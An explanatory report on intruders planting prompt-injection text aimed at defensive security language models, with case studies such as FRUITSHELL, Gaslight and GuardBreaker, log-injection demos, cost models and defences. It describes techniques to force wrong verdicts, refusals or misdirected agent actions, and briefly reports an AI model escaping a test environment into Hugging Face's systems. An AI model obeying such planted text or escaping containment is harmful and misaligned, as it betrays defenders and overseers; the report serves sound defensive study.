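# How likely intruders are to target defensive language models

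## What does it mean for an intruder to target a defensive language model?

A defensive language model reads alerts, logs, emails and suspicious files for the people who protect an organisation's computers. Intruders write much of this evidence, so they can control some of the text the model reads. Some malware authors have begun to add sentences whose only purpose is to influence the model. How much this matters depends on the model's job and on how its answer is used.

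### Security operations and the models inside them

Many organisations run a security operations centre (SOC), the team and tools that watch their systems for intrusions and respond to them. *The Augmented Analyst* (Hubbard, 2026), a post for the security training institute SANS, divides this work into collecting data, detecting threats, triaging alerts, investigating the ones that matter and responding to confirmed threats. Triage is the first sorting of alerts into harmless, suspicious and urgent.

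Defenders work from telemetry, the records that computers, networks and cloud services send them. Most of it ends up in a security information and event management system (SIEM). According to the Australian Signals Directorate's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025), a SIEM gathers logs from across a network, compares them with a baseline of ordinary activity, applies rules and filters, and raises alerts. Endpoint detection and response (EDR) is software that runs on each computer. IBM's *What is endpoint detection and response (EDR)?* describes it as continuously collecting data from laptops, servers and other devices, analysing it in real time and responding automatically to some threats. Some SOCs also automate part of the response across the network, with prepared "playbooks" that quarantine a machine, block traffic or revoke credentials.

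All these rules produce many false alarms. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that staff who face too many of them develop "alert fatigue" and miss real incidents or respond late. Vendors now sell language models as the remedy, usually as agents, which can take several steps and use tools without a person directing each one. Google Cloud says that its triage agent has investigated over 5 million alerts and does in 60 seconds what typically takes an analyst 30 minutes. Microsoft offers an agent that decides whether an alert is malicious or a false alarm without step-by-step human input. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Microsoft Takes Perception Agentic Security Platform Out of Preview* that in November 2026 the company also took Perception out of preview. Perception is a platform of coordinated security agents, four of which work on defense.

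SANS (2026) surveyed 444 practitioners and found that 79% of SOCs used AI or machine-learning tools, but only 36% had built them into a defined workflow. The share using language models is probably lower than 79%, because the category includes older statistical detectors. Using a model outside a defined workflow can limit what an intruder achieves by targeting it. If an analyst pastes a log into a chatbot, the chatbot reads any text the intruder left there, but its answer has no effect unless the analyst believes it.

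Defenders also use language models to analyze malware. In *AI-Assisted Malware Analysis Tips*, Zeltser (2026) recommends having an agent do the initial triage of a sample, decode hidden strings, explain code and draft the report, while the human analyst checks the findings and is responsible for the conclusions. Google sells a service that analyzes a sample's code and file structure and describes what the malware does. Other tools look for malicious packages among the ready-made code that developers download from public registries such as npm and PyPI.

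Products differ in how far they let a model act on its own conclusions. TechInformed notes that Google's product language leaves analysts in control of "critical, high-impact actions". Microsoft's *Ignite 2026* (2026) announces a preview feature, on by default, that picks temporary protections for vulnerable systems and applies them autonomously during an active attack. A security agent's response permissions are the actions it is allowed to take, from closing an alert to isolating a computer.

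Each of these models runs inside a harness, the software that selects the model's input, sets its instructions and handles its output. Whoever builds the harness makes important decisions about how much of a long file the model sees, whether a "benign" answer closes the alert or only moves it down a queue, and what happens if the model returns no answer.

### Prompt injection, and evidence that intruders write

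Prompt injection is text that someone places in material a model reads, to make the model treat it as an instruction or to steer the answer in some other way. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives an example from recruitment in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. A company uses a model to score each CV against the requirements of a job. One applicant hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. The attack works if the model follows that line as an instruction instead of treating it as part of the CV.

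SQL injection is an older, similar attack, in which an attacker types database commands into an ordinary web form and a badly written site runs them. Programmers can prevent it by sending the command and the user's input to the database separately, so that the database never runs the input. This separation isn't possible with a language model, which receives the instruction and the CV as one run of text and predicts what comes next. Developers can train a model to give priority to its instructions, or mark the untrusted passages as data. David C accepts that such measures make an attack harder, but doubts that any of them will ever prevent it completely.

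The records a SOC most needs to read are the ones an attacker produced, whereas a company that screens CVs can assume that most applicants are honest. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) describes how an attacker with no password and no foothold inside the network can plant text in those records by sending a request to the organisation's public website. The server logs the address requested, the name the visitor's browser gives for itself and any data submitted with the request. A failed login also records the username that was tried. The visitor chooses all of these, so a request that probes the site for a SQL injection flaw can also carry a short note, written as if by a SOC administrator, saying that the entry is harmless. The SIEM correctly stores both, and the model later reads them together.

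An intruder needs no extra step to deliver text to a language model that reads the logs. Pandey and Bhujang assume an attacker who knows that some model reads them but has never seen its prompt, so the attacker needs to know little. The defender can't just discard the intruder's words, because they are the evidence. A username that contains a paragraph of English is itself a good reason to be suspicious.

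### Wrong verdict, no verdict, misdirected action

*Poisoning the SOC*, Seymour's poster at the hacker conference DEF CON 34, lists what an intruder might want to do to a defensive agent: steer its conclusions, stop it from reaching any, or turn its tools against the environment it protects.

An intruder's most obvious aim is to make the model reach a wrong verdict. Fetterman (2026), in *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*, describes a malicious script that opens with a comment falsely assuring any AI reader that the code only generates prime numbers. Pandey and Bhujang count a manipulation as successful if the model's summary leaves out the attack, or if the model recommends doing nothing. In their tests of summaries, planted text often made the model omit or play down the attack without labelling it "benign", so a defender who checked only the labels would have noticed very little.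 An intruder may even prefer a false alarm to a false all-clear. Seymour mentions decoy investigations, in which the agent pursues something that does not matter.

An intruder can use a model's own safety rules to keep it from reaching any verdict. Commercial models decline certain requests, and the security company ESET found an attack script with a comment asking for help building a nuclear weapon, apparently so that a scanning model would refuse to read further. Schneier (2026), in *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis*, reports the same trick with text about nuclear and biological weapons. Intruders also try to stop models without triggering a refusal. The backdoor in SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) contains fake error messages that imitate a harness, to make the model treat its session as failing. A package that ESET mentions repeats one stock phrase tens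 of thousands of times, probably to use up the amount of text a model can take in at once.

How much an intruder gains from a silent model depends almost entirely on the harness. If the harness sends every unfinished case to a person, the intruder gains some delay and perhaps draws unwelcome attention. Cisco Talos' *Sorry, I can’t help with that* (2026) treats even the delay as serious, because it may give an attacker time to finish. If the harness treats silence as "nothing found", the file goes through. This is a real possibility; Zeltser tells analysts to check that an agent has not reported a crashed tool as one that found nothing. Models also refuse legitimate security questions that trigger a safety rule, so a count of refusals is a poor measure of sabotage.

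Misdirected action is possible only if the model has tools. David C says such a model could do as much damage as an attacker with direct access to the same tools. *LogJack* (2026), a study of agents that read cloud logs and can run commands, shows that a planted log entry can get some models to execute the attacker's command. In a SOC, the equivalent might be an agent that cuts off a healthy server or locks out an administrator during an incident. ESET also raises the possibility that an intruder could hijack an agent's calls to its analysis tools, such as the unpackers that open compressed malware, and use them to run malicious code.

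A model's verdict is sometimes also an action. Microsoft's triage agent resolves false alarms, so when such an agent wrongly labels an alert a false alarm, it can also take the alert off the list. Check Point Research, writing about a malware sample from June 2025, asked how far anyone should trust a model that reads hostile input, decides the final verdict and may also be allowed to run commands. An intruder gains much more by fooling such a model than by fooling an assistant whose every answer a person checks.

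### Files and telemetry

The planted text reaches the model by one of two main routes, and they suit different intruders.

In the file route, the text is inside the file being analyzed. Fetterman describes a tool that extracts readable text from a suspicious file, including any comments in the code, and submits it to a language model, which gives a verdict or explains to an analyst what a function does. A comment has no effect when the program runs, and it can be as long as its author likes. Cisco Talos, the security research group where Fetterman works, calls malware of this kind "AI-analysis evasion". The author writes the text once and every copy of the file includes it, usually with no way of knowing who will analyze it, which could be the victim's own SOC, a package scanner or a researcher on another continent.

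In the telemetry route, the text sits in a record of what the intruder did. It has less room there and is more likely to be altered before the model reads it. A SIEM converts logs from many formats, and a long or unusual value may lose its end or its punctuation in the process. Pandey and Bhujang used synthetic logs, and they acknowledge that the truncation and clutter of real ones could either help or hurt an attack. The intruder's advantage is timing, because a log entry goes to one chosen organisation and the model that reads it may be the one judging the intrusion while it is still going on. Phishing emails fall between the routes, since the message is itself analysed, much like a file, but arrives in a particular organisation's alert queue.

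The routes also differ in how much outsiders can see. People often upload suspicious files to VirusTotal, a public scanning service, and researchers can search such collections for sentences addressed to an AI. Logs mostly stay with the organisation that recorded them. A tally of known cases will therefore be biased towards files, whichever route intruders prefer.

### Attempt, effect and harm

Someone who calls these attacks "likely" may mean that intruders often try them, that the intruder's text often changes the model's output, or that the changed output often harms defenders. These claims are easy to confuse, and each needs different evidence.

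Suppose a company receives a malicious script with a comment saying it is safe. The comment is an attempt to target a model, even if no model ever reads it. If a model reads the script and classifies it as harmless because of the comment, the attempt has had an effect. If an employee then opens the script, but EDR software detects its malicious behavior and blocks it, the company suffers no harm. But if the company releases files from quarantine based only on the model's verdict and has no EDR on the employee's machine, the same wrong verdict leads to an intrusion.

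For a single intrusion, the chance of harm by this path is a product:

P(harm) = P(attempt) × P(effect, given an attempt) × P(harm, given an effect)

With invented figures of 20%, 30% and 5%, the result is 0.3%. Someone looking at the 20% could call the practice common, and someone looking at the 0.3% could call it rare, without disagreeing about the facts. The terms also influence one another. A low success rate need not discourage intruders if trying takes almost no effort, and Fetterman reports a technique that is easy to add and whose best versions steered about 35% of test runs. An intruder who can pick a victim with a weak harness will succeed more often than any average suggests.

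The percentage also depends on whether it is measured per intrusion or per organisation. If 1% of intrusions carried planted text, an organisation that faced 100 intrusion attempts in a year would have about a 63% chance of meeting at least one with planted text (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). This assumes the attempts are independent, but in real campaigns they are not.

"Target" also has a loose and a strict sense. In the loose sense, a comment addressed to any AI that opens the file counts as an attempt, but it shows only that the writer thinks AI readers exist. In the strict sense, the intruder aims at one particular defender's vendor stack, which requires knowledge that someone writing a generic comment does not need, namely which security products and models that defender uses.

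Attempts are the easiest quantity in the product to observe, at least in files, and researchers can measure effects in a laboratory. Harm is much harder to observe. When the planted text succeeds, the remaining evidence is an alert that the SOC has closed as harmless, which analysts have little reason to reopen.

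## Have intruders already tried it?

Intruders have tried to target defensive language models, but the known attempts are few. Since January 2025, malware authors have put text meant for language models into attack scripts, packages for software developers, and tools that researchers tie to Russia and North Korea. Almost all of this text was in files. None of the cases below shows such text misleading a defender's model during a real intrusion.

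### Two early samples

The earliest known example is FRUITSHELL, from January 2025, a short script in PowerShell, the command language built into Windows. It opens a reverse shell, a connection from the victim's computer back to the attacker's that lets the attacker type commands. The name comes from its variables, which the author named after fruit. This is the script whose opening comment calls it a prime-number generator in order to get a wrong verdict. Fetterman points out that it contains no code for generating prime numbers.

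It's less clear who wrote the comment. Recorded Future's *AI Malware* describes FRUITSHELL as a script for penetration testers, whom organisations hire to break into their own systems. Fetterman links to a copy on GitHub, the public code-sharing site, and adds that Google's threat analysts have reported the script active in the wild. Both accounts can be true, because criminals often pick up testers' tools. If so, whoever wrote the comment may have had a client's permission, and a criminal who used the script later may never have read its first two lines. Fetterman doesn't name any defender whose model was misled by the comment.

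Five months later, in early June 2025, someone in the Netherlands anonymously uploaded to VirusTotal a sample with the name Skynet in its code, according to Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025). The program looks half finished. It checks for signs of a virtual machine and installs a client for the anonymity network Tor, but it also sets up resources it never uses, and it prints the files it collects to the screen instead of sending them. Check Point's analysts were tempted to call it a proof of concept, and they report no attack that used it.

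Skynet's author also wanted the model to report the file as clean. Check Point's analysts gave the sample to two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4.1, and both ignored the planted text and went on with the analysis. The analysts thought the text was poorly worded and suspected that it was nowhere near working. Both models are now long out of date, so the result is mostly evidence about this one clumsy text. Check Point still expected many more attempts, because malware authors had found hundreds of ways around sandboxes, which are isolated machines for running suspicious files.

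### Malicious packages

Later cases came from people who publish malicious packages on npm and PyPI. These attackers have good reason to expect software to read their code, because security companies scan new uploads automatically. A malicious package is useful to them only while developers can still download it.

ESET's *GuardBreaker* (2026) collects several examples. Two security companies, Socket and StepSecurity, examined a PyPI campaign called Hades. Socket found fake system instructions in the packages, along with material likely to trigger a model's safety rules, all placed before the malicious JavaScript. StepSecurity found a prompt telling any model that read the file to ignore the malicious code and report the package as clean. So the people behind Hades tried to get both a refusal and a wrong verdict in the same campaign. The npm package with the repeated stock phrase, also on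 ESET's list, was apparently meant to prevent any verdict.

SentinelLABS also mentions that the leaked code of Shai-Hulud, a worm that spreads through npm packages, includes a string meant to stop Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, from analyzing the file. Most planted text would suit any AI that reads it, but this string was written for one company's models. That is closer to targeting in the strict sense, though the string still isn't aimed at any particular defender. SentinelLABS mentions it only in connection with the leaked code, so it is unclear whether the copies that attacked real developers also had it.

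Hades and the npm package count as real operations because developers could install both from public registries. ESET does not say who was behind either one, or report that the text deceived any scanner's model. Socket and StepSecurity evidently caught the Hades packages anyway. Another company's scanner may have missed them, but that company would not have known to report it.

### Two state-linked cases

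Gaslight is the most elaborate attempt so far. It's a backdoor for Macs that can steal browser data, command histories and a copy of the keychain, where macOS stores passwords. Someone uploaded it to VirusTotal on May 22, 2026, and it surfaced in early June, when Apple added it to XProtect, the malware blocker built into macOS.

The planted text is 3.5 kilobytes long and consists of 38 fake system messages. They report an expired token, exhausted memory, a full disk and repeated failed operations, to make the model abandon the analysis, cut it short or refuse it. The author also copied the kind of markers a harness uses to separate a file's contents from its own instructions. Apart from the planted text, Gaslight has few of the usual defenses against analysis.

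SentinelLABS links Gaslight to North Korea with high confidence, largely because of Apple's detection rules. The rule that catches the Gaslight file belongs to a family that SentinelLABS associates with North Korean activity, and a sibling sample triggers another rule with the same association.

There is much less evidence about what Gaslight did. It is far more complete than Skynet, but SentinelLABS names no victim. The operator supplies the settings when the program runs, and the sample came without them, so the researchers worked from the code alone. They published no test of the 38 messages on a model. They do report that VirusTotal's static engines still had not flagged the file on June 23. The planted text is unlikely to be the reason, because static engines mostly look for known patterns in a file without running it, and they don't interpret messages such as a false report of a full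 disk.

The OECD's *North Korea-Linked Gaslight Malware Uses Prompt Injection to Evade AI Analysis*, an AI-generated entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, classifies Gaslight as an incident in which a misled AI system contributed to data theft. But SentinelLABS reported neither a misled system nor a theft. Anyone who uses such a database to count successful attacks will count this attempt as a success.

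The best evidence of use in a real operation is GuardBreaker, ESET's name for the comment that asks for help building a nuclear weapon. ESET found it in a script that the Russia-aligned group UAC-0099 used in the early stages of an attack on a target in Ukraine. The script downloads and installs MATCHBOIL, a program that only this group uses. Markovic (2026), in *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware*, adds that UAC-0099 typically targets transport and energy organisations. The group has also passed access to its victims on to Sandworm, a hacking group with links to Russian military intelligence. CERT-UA, Ukraine's national computer emergency team, had documented the same chain of malware in July 2026.

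The group wanted a refusal, and ESET concludes from the comment that it thought the target's defenses might include an AI system. That's plausible, but the comment would be just as useful against outside researchers who use models. In other recent attacks, UAC-0099 checked infected computers for IDA and Wireshark, which analysts use to take programs apart and to record network traffic. Few office computers at a power company have IDA, so the group clearly worries about people who study its malware, and it may have written the comment for their models rather than for the target's SOC. ESET does not describe any model that stopped reading because of the comment.

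### Talos's count

Individual cases don't show how often intruders try this. Fetterman reported in October 2026 that he and his colleagues at Cisco Talos had counted 84 distinct samples collected from January 2025 through July 2026. The samples belong to four malware families, FRUITSHELL and three others that Talos calls PLOTSAFE, HOLLOWCLAD and MANTLEMAZE.

That is between four and five samples a month worldwide. VirusTotal receives vastly more malicious files in a single day. The 84 samples also reflect fewer than 84 decisions to try the technique, because a family is a set of related files and one author may have produced dozens of them. Security companies often give the same malware different names, so one of Talos's families may already be among the cases above, and adding those cases to the total could count it twice.

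The count depends on how Talos searches. *Introducing CAIRN* (Fetterman, 2026) describes a toolkit that works from metadata without opening the malware. The metadata includes readable text that a scanning service extracted from the file, the file's behavior in a sandbox and its antivirus labels. One filter looks for text explicitly addressed to AI analysis systems. A search like this will find a comment that opens by greeting language models. It is more likely to miss text that doesn't mention AI, which could include a fake memory error or a request for help with a weapon. The true number of such files is therefore probably higher than 84.

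The number that reached a victim is probably much lower. *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026), by Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, covers a wider class, malware that involves AI in any way. Unit 42 found only 12 of its 405 samples on computers that the company's software protects. The researchers concluded that most of the material in this area was proof-of-concept code, security testing and uploads by other researchers.

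### What copying shows

Talos also found FRUITSHELL's comment, word for word, in nine other scripts. They appeared over the 15 months after someone first submitted FRUITSHELL to VirusTotal, and came from at least four actors. None of the nine is a version of FRUITSHELL, so their authors copied only the comment. Fetterman finds it more interesting that the scripts vary so much in quality, from simple ones to ROZESHELL, an advanced collection of scripts.

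An intruder can make an attempt of this kind by copying two lines, which takes a few seconds and no knowledge of how language models work.

Copying is poor evidence that the trick works, though. The nine scripts repeat the story about prime numbers word for word from the original. An attacker who had tried the comment on a real scanner would probably have changed something, if only to describe the script more believably. The copyists seem to have added it in case it helped, and most would never have learned whether it did. Talos's figure of about 35% for the best techniques came out in October 2026, too late to guide them.

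Nine scripts in 15 months is also fairly few for something so easy to copy. Perhaps most malware authors have not heard of the comment or do not think it is worth adding two lines. They may also write their own versions, which a search for the original wording would not find. Copying the comment exactly is risky, because a defender who knows it can find every script that contains it with a single search.

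### Emails and web pages

Email ought to be the best place to look for more cases, since filters read every message and attackers send them by the million.

Intruders seem to have targeted defensive language models in at least one phishing campaign. TechNadu's *Gmail Hidden Prompts Suggest Attackers Attempt AI Prompt Injection* describes emails that warn of an expiring password and lead to a fake Gmail login page. An email often has two versions of its text, a formatted one that the mail program displays and a plain one that few people see. The attackers put their prompts in the plain one, apparently for AI tools that screen mail. The rest of the campaign closely resembled an earlier one that used fake voicemail notices. If the same people ran both, they added the hidden prompts to a method that already worked.

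Other reports use the term prompt injection more loosely. Hackread's *Scammers Use Hidden Text to Bypass AI Email Filters in Phishing Scams* applies it to research by the email security company Sublime Security. According to CyberMaterial, the hidden text in these emails is harmless writing copied from published fiction or from brand newsletters, including one by Adidas. It contains no message to a model, and the scammers use it to dilute the suspicious parts of the email until a filter rates the whole as safe. Spammers were padding messages with innocent words to fool statistical filters long before language models existed. CyberMaterial writes that the padding tricks AI filters, but this is evidence about machine-learning filters in general and only weak evidence on whether criminals are trying to instruct a language model.

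Microsoft (2026) searched email for hidden instructions written in Unicode tag characters, an invisible copy of the ordinary keyboard characters. Most programs don't display them, so a person can't see a sentence written in them, but a model that receives the raw text can read it. At first the search kept matching the flag emojis of England, Scotland and Wales, which use the same characters. After the researchers excluded those, the remaining matches were mostly harmless residue from mail systems, plus messages from security researchers who were forwarding or testing the trick.

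On February 9, 2026, the daily count of flagged messages jumped from about 21,000 to more than 1.3 million. The increase came from a phishing campaign offering business loans, which put a single invisible character in the middle of words such as "funding" so that filters looking for those words would miss them. The campaign ran for about three months, on weekdays only, and accounted for roughly 96% of what the search flagged. The researchers read a sample of the messages and found no instructions to an AI, though the count alone would have looked like an enormous wave of prompt injection.

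Microsoft's search comes closer to a base rate than Talos's count because it covered a huge amount of ordinary mail instead of files that people already found suspicious. The search looked for only one way of hiding text, and it found almost no real attempts to instruct a model that way. It would have missed the Gmail campaign if those prompts were in ordinary letters or in white text on a white background.

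Scammers have also targeted AI systems that review advertisements. Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents* describes a web page, first reported in December 2025, that advertised military-style glasses with a fake discount and invented customer comments. The page's code contained a hidden prompt meant to make an AI reviewer approve it. Unit 42 knew of no earlier case of this kind and no confirmed success against an ad checker in actual use. An ad reviewer works outside a SOC, but its job is similar because it reads material from strangers and decides whether to let it through.

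Criminals have also started to sell tools for prompt injection. *Notes from Underground*, by the email security company Proofpoint, describes closed forums where sellers offer generators for emails, PDFs, calendar invitations and web pages with hidden prompts, starting at about $150 a month. The sellers advertise them for stealing data from office assistants, and most of the prompts are not aimed at defenders' models. The prompt in one invitation instructs the victim's AI assistant to upload data to the attacker and then delete the prompt, and one in a PDF instructs it to send every spreadsheet to an email address. Some buyers may use the same tools against mail scanners. Proofpoint says that most reporting on prompt injection still comes from researchers rather than from attacks, and its one concrete example of criminal use is the scam page that Unit 42 found.

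### Logs

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no confirmed public case of a criminal using log entries to mislead a SOC's model. Intruders have used the file route, but the known attacks through telemetry have so far all come from researchers.

Churchill (2026), in *The firewall blocked the attack*, reports on a demonstration at DEF CON in August 2026. The security company Tenet sent a web request with an instruction hidden in one of its headers, the lines of technical information that accompany a request. The firewall blocked the request as hostile and recorded it in full. An AI agent later read the instruction while reviewing the logs and followed it. The agent had access to the company's account with Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure provider, and changed the records that direct the company's web and email traffic, sending the traffic where the attacker wanted.

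One leading coding agent obeyed in nine of ten attempts. Tenet also counted 48 organisations with the same exposed setup, at least six of them in the Fortune 500. Churchill takes this as proof that the problem already exists outside the laboratory. The exposure is real, but Tenet's count doesn't show that intruders have attacked any of these organisations in this way.

The lack of criminal cases is hard to interpret, since outsiders rarely see an organisation's logs. But if intruders were sending such notes to websites everywhere, somebody should have noticed by now. Security researchers run honeypots, decoy servers that record whatever visitors send, and a sentence addressed to an AI would stand out there. Honeypots wouldn't catch an intruder who planted one note in the logs of one chosen company. The lack of cases is therefore some evidence against widespread use, but hardly any against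 careful, targeted use.

Firewalls and SIEMs keep the text, so a vendor that holds the logs of thousands of customers could get a better answer by searching those logs for sentences addressed to an AI, much as Microsoft searched its customers' mail. No vendor seems to have published a count of such sentences.

### Who has tried, and who is missing

| Kind of attacker | Known cases | Real operation? | What they wanted |
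|---|---|---|---|
| Testers and hobbyists | FRUITSHELL, Skynet | FRUITSHELL, perhaps in other people's hands; no sign of it for Skynet | Wrong verdict |
| Package-registry attackers | Hades, Shai-Hulud, the npm package with the repeated phrase | Yes, though the Shai-Hulud string may exist only in leaked code | Mostly no verdict; in Hades also a wrong one |
| State groups | Gaslight (North Korea), GuardBreaker (Russia-aligned) | GuardBreaker yes; no known victim for Gaslight | No verdict |
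| Phishers and scammers | The Gmail campaign, the scam advertisement | Yes | Approval of the advertisement; unclear for the emails |
| Ransomware crews | None | | |

The table lists FRUITSHELL under testers because of Recorded Future's description, and Skynet under hobbyists because it looks unfinished. Either placement could be wrong. At least four other actors copied FRUITSHELL's comment, but the table omits them because Fetterman does not identify them. They may belong in any row.

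Testers and hobbyists tried the idea first, and at least two state-linked groups had tried it within about a year and a half. The two samples from the first half of 2025 were written to get a clean verdict from the model, while both state-linked tools and most of the later package attacks were written to stop it from reaching any verdict. With so few cases, this change may be chance, or attackers may have come to think that a refusal is easier to provoke than a false verdict. Nobody in the table tried to make a defender's agent act against its owner, although tools sold on criminal forums are meant to do that with office assistants.

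Ransomware crews are the most conspicuous absence from the recorded cases. They break into companies that have SOCs, often spend time inside the network before encrypting anything, and would benefit if a model wrongly closed an alert during that time. More generally, there is no recorded case of any intruder working inside a network and leaving text for the model monitoring it. None of the cases has a known link to a Chinese or Iranian group either.

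Companies that respond to intrusions are better placed to see intruders who try this than researchers who collect malware. Sophos, which monitors customers' networks, reviewed its casework from July 2025 to June 2026. Its staff had tagged 86 cases as involving AI in some way, and on review they confirmed 34 as adversarial AI activity. That category is broad. The further cases that Sophos added include a backdoor that an attacker built with an AI coding agent and a fake website for Anthropic's Claude, so planted text probably explains few of the 34, if any. The 86 may also leave out any intruder whose planted text worked.

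## What would an intruder gain, and when is it worth trying?

Adding a sentence to a malicious file takes seconds, so the effort rarely deters an intruder. The decision depends more on how much the intruder would gain if the sentence worked and lose if it drew attention. Both depend on the intruder's aim and on how much the defender lets the model decide on its own.

### A closed alert

Planted text that gets an alert closed helps an intruder only if somebody would otherwise have investigated that alert. Fuchs (2026) writes in *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* that enterprises face more than 3,000 alerts a day, and that in many organisations nearly half of all alerts are never investigated. But a SOC often buys a model to read the alerts that nobody had time for. Against such a SOC, planted text can at best leave the intruder's alert uninvestigated, as it would have been before the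 SOC had the model.

Getting one alert closed is also rarely enough for an intruder. David Bianco, who writes for Cisco Talos, describes an "Attacker's Dilemma" in which an attacker has to avoid notice at every step because the defender only has to notice once. Suppose an intrusion sets off five alerts, and planted text has a 35% chance of getting each one closed. If the five outcomes are independent, the intruder gets past all of them about 0.5% of the time. They probably aren't independent, because text that fools a model once is likely to fool it again, so the real figure would be between 0.5% and 35%.

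A single wrong verdict is worth much more to an intruder when few other checks follow it. If a scanner passes a malicious npm package, developers can install it until someone else notices. If a mail filter passes a phishing email, the employee who opens it may be the last check. This may partly explain why the known cases involve files and emails, and none involves an intruder already inside a network.

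A wrongly closed alert may stay closed for a long time. In *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights*, Bromiley (2026) reports on a survey of 536 security and IT staff whose organisations use AI for security or plan to. To judge whether the AI works, 45% track the time and money it saves, but only 25% track recall, the share of real threats it catches. A SOC that looks only at savings would count the wrongly closed alert as a success. However, 41% run the AI's analyses in parallel with traditional systems, and some of them would find the mistake that way.

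### Delay

Bianco argues, in a piece Cisco Talos published in August 2026, that a refusal can stall an automated investigation until a person takes over, which gives the attacker time. He mainly blames guardrails, the safety limits that outside providers build into their models, and wants each SOC to set its own limits in its harness.

Refusals can slow the response to an intrusion. According to Cisco Talos' *The Safety Penalty*, an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from a test environment in July 2026 and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. When Hugging Face tried to investigate, its usual cloud model refused the forensic work. The company switched to GLM-5.2, which anyone can download and run without the provider's restrictions, and the switch delayed its response. The article mentions no planted text, so the forensic request alone seems to have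 triggered the refusal. An intruder who puts a question about nuclear weapons in a script is trying to cause the same kind of delay.

If the case goes to an analyst who starts on it immediately, the intruder gains only a short delay, equal to the time the model would have saved. Prophet Security's *State of AI in the SOC 2026* (2026), a vendor's survey of 250 people, reports an average of about 75 minutes per investigation and a reduction of about a third with AI, which makes the delay about 25 minutes. Google Cloud's figures for its own agent imply a similar delay. Waiting for the analyst could add much more, especially at night in a SOC with nobody on shift.

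An extra 25 minutes would help an intruder who needs ten more to finish copying a database. But spies who hope to stay in a network for months would gain very little from the delay, and the refusal might lead a person to look closely at a file that the model would otherwise have handled alone.

Defenders can also shorten the delay. *The Safety Penalty* suggests a gateway that detects refusals and sends the refused request to a second, less restricted model under the SOC's control. WWT's *Stop Defending at the Refusal Boundary*, a blog post by an IT services company, recommends that defenders apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program and OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, which make refusals less likely in authorized defensive work. A SOC that does either of these gives an intruder less reason to try to trigger a refusal.

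### The defender's own permissions

An intruder could gain the most from an agent that can change the network. Nguyen tested this on a working detection system whose language model read logs and could send orders to a firewall without human approval. The attacker had no access to the security operations center and could only cause activity that a monitored computer would log. In three of eight scenarios, text planted in those logs led to a harmful action, and in one of them the system blocked the network's own gateway.

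Nguyen then added a rule that every detail of a privileged action, such as the address to block, must come from a trusted field that ordinary software extracted from the log. With the full defense, none of the eight attacks succeeded. The test covered one model in one installation, so it shows that such an attack is possible but is weak evidence of how often it would work elsewhere.

Blocking a gateway would suit a saboteur, but it would be an odd choice for a data thief because it might cut off the thief too. A thief would rather have the agent unblock an address or leave an infected computer connected. An intruder could also try to get the agent to run malicious code. Sandle (2026), in *AI security tools can be manipulated into running malware, researchers warn*, reports that research called Friendly Fire found this weakness in security agents. If the agent runs outside an isolated machine,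 the intruder gets a new foothold, possibly with the security team's access.

### How human review changes the payoff

The same planted text can be worth almost nothing against one SOC and a great deal against another.

| What the model may do | Gain from a wrong verdict | Gain from a refusal | Gain from a misdirected action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advise, with a person reviewing every verdict | Only what the reviewer misses | The time an analyst needs to do the work by hand | None, unless a person carries out bad advice |
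| Close alerts alone | The alert disappears from the queue | Delay, or a missed attack if the harness treats silence as "nothing found" | Little beyond the closed alert |
| Act on the network | The alert disappears and nobody isolates the computer | Automatic containment may not start | Possibly large: a blocked gateway, a lifted block or a new foothold |

The top row assumes that the reviewer actually checks the model's output. For *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 SOC practitioners from 17 organisations between January 2025 and April 2026. Most stressed checking a model's output before it takes effect, but a few admitted that they don't always do so. The practitioners named time pressure and exhaustion among the reasons. One SOC manager expected the checks to disappear gradually, with people skipping more reviews because the model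 has been right so far, until it makes decisions that nobody meant to leave to it.

The intruder benefits from this without doing anything. A SOC's written policy may put it in the top row while its night shift works as if it were in the middle row.

The head of security at a firm with more than 150,000 employees told Thurner and colleagues that a model there already handles part of incident response, including the triage of "impossible traveler" alerts. These alerts appear when one account logs in from two distant places in an implausibly short time, which can happen after an intruder steals a password. Such an alert is mostly an account name, times and locations, so an intruder has little room to plant text in it. A SOC could therefore automate triage for some kinds of alerts with much less risk than for others.

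### A rule for when trying pays

An intruder who weighed all this up would add the text when

a × r × s × G > c + d × L

The left side is the expected gain:

- a is the chance that a model reads the evidence.
- r is the chance that the text survives to reach the model.
- s is the chance that it works once the model has read it.
- G is what the intruder gains if it does.

The right side is the expected cost:

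- c is the cost of adding the text.
- d is the added chance that the defender detects the intruder because of the text.
- L is what the intruder loses in that case.

G includes only what the intruder gains beyond what they would have got without the text. G is small for someone who can already evade the SOC with a stolen password, however valuable the network is.

This example uses r = 0.5, s = 0.35, c = 50 and G = L = 100,000, in any currency. The numbers are invented, though s matches what Fetterman reported for the best techniques. The table varies the other two parameters.

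| Illustrative case | a | d | Expected gain | Expected cost | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.3 | 0.05 | 5,250 | 5,050 | 200 |
| More SOCs use models | 0.6 | 0.05 | 10,500 | 5,050 | 5,450 |
| The text is easier to detect | 0.3 | 0.2 | 5,250 | 20,050 | −14,800 |

At the starting values, trying is barely worthwhile. Adding the text accounts for only 50 of the 5,050 cost, so it hardly matters. Because G equals L, the decision mainly depends on how the 5.25% chance that the text works compares with the 5% chance that it gives the intrusion away.

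Doubling the adoption of models doubles the expected gain but multiplies the net gain by about 27, because the costs stay the same. An intruder breaks even when adoption reaches a = 0.29. If many intruders faced similar numbers, few would have a reason to try until adoption passed that level, and many would soon afterwards. Adoption could therefore grow slowly and still lead to a fairly sudden rise in attempts.

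Detection has an even stronger effect. With d at 0.2, even if a model read every piece of evidence in every SOC, the expected gain would be 17,500, less than the cost of 20,050. A defender who can reliably recognize planted text could therefore discourage these intruders without giving up the model.

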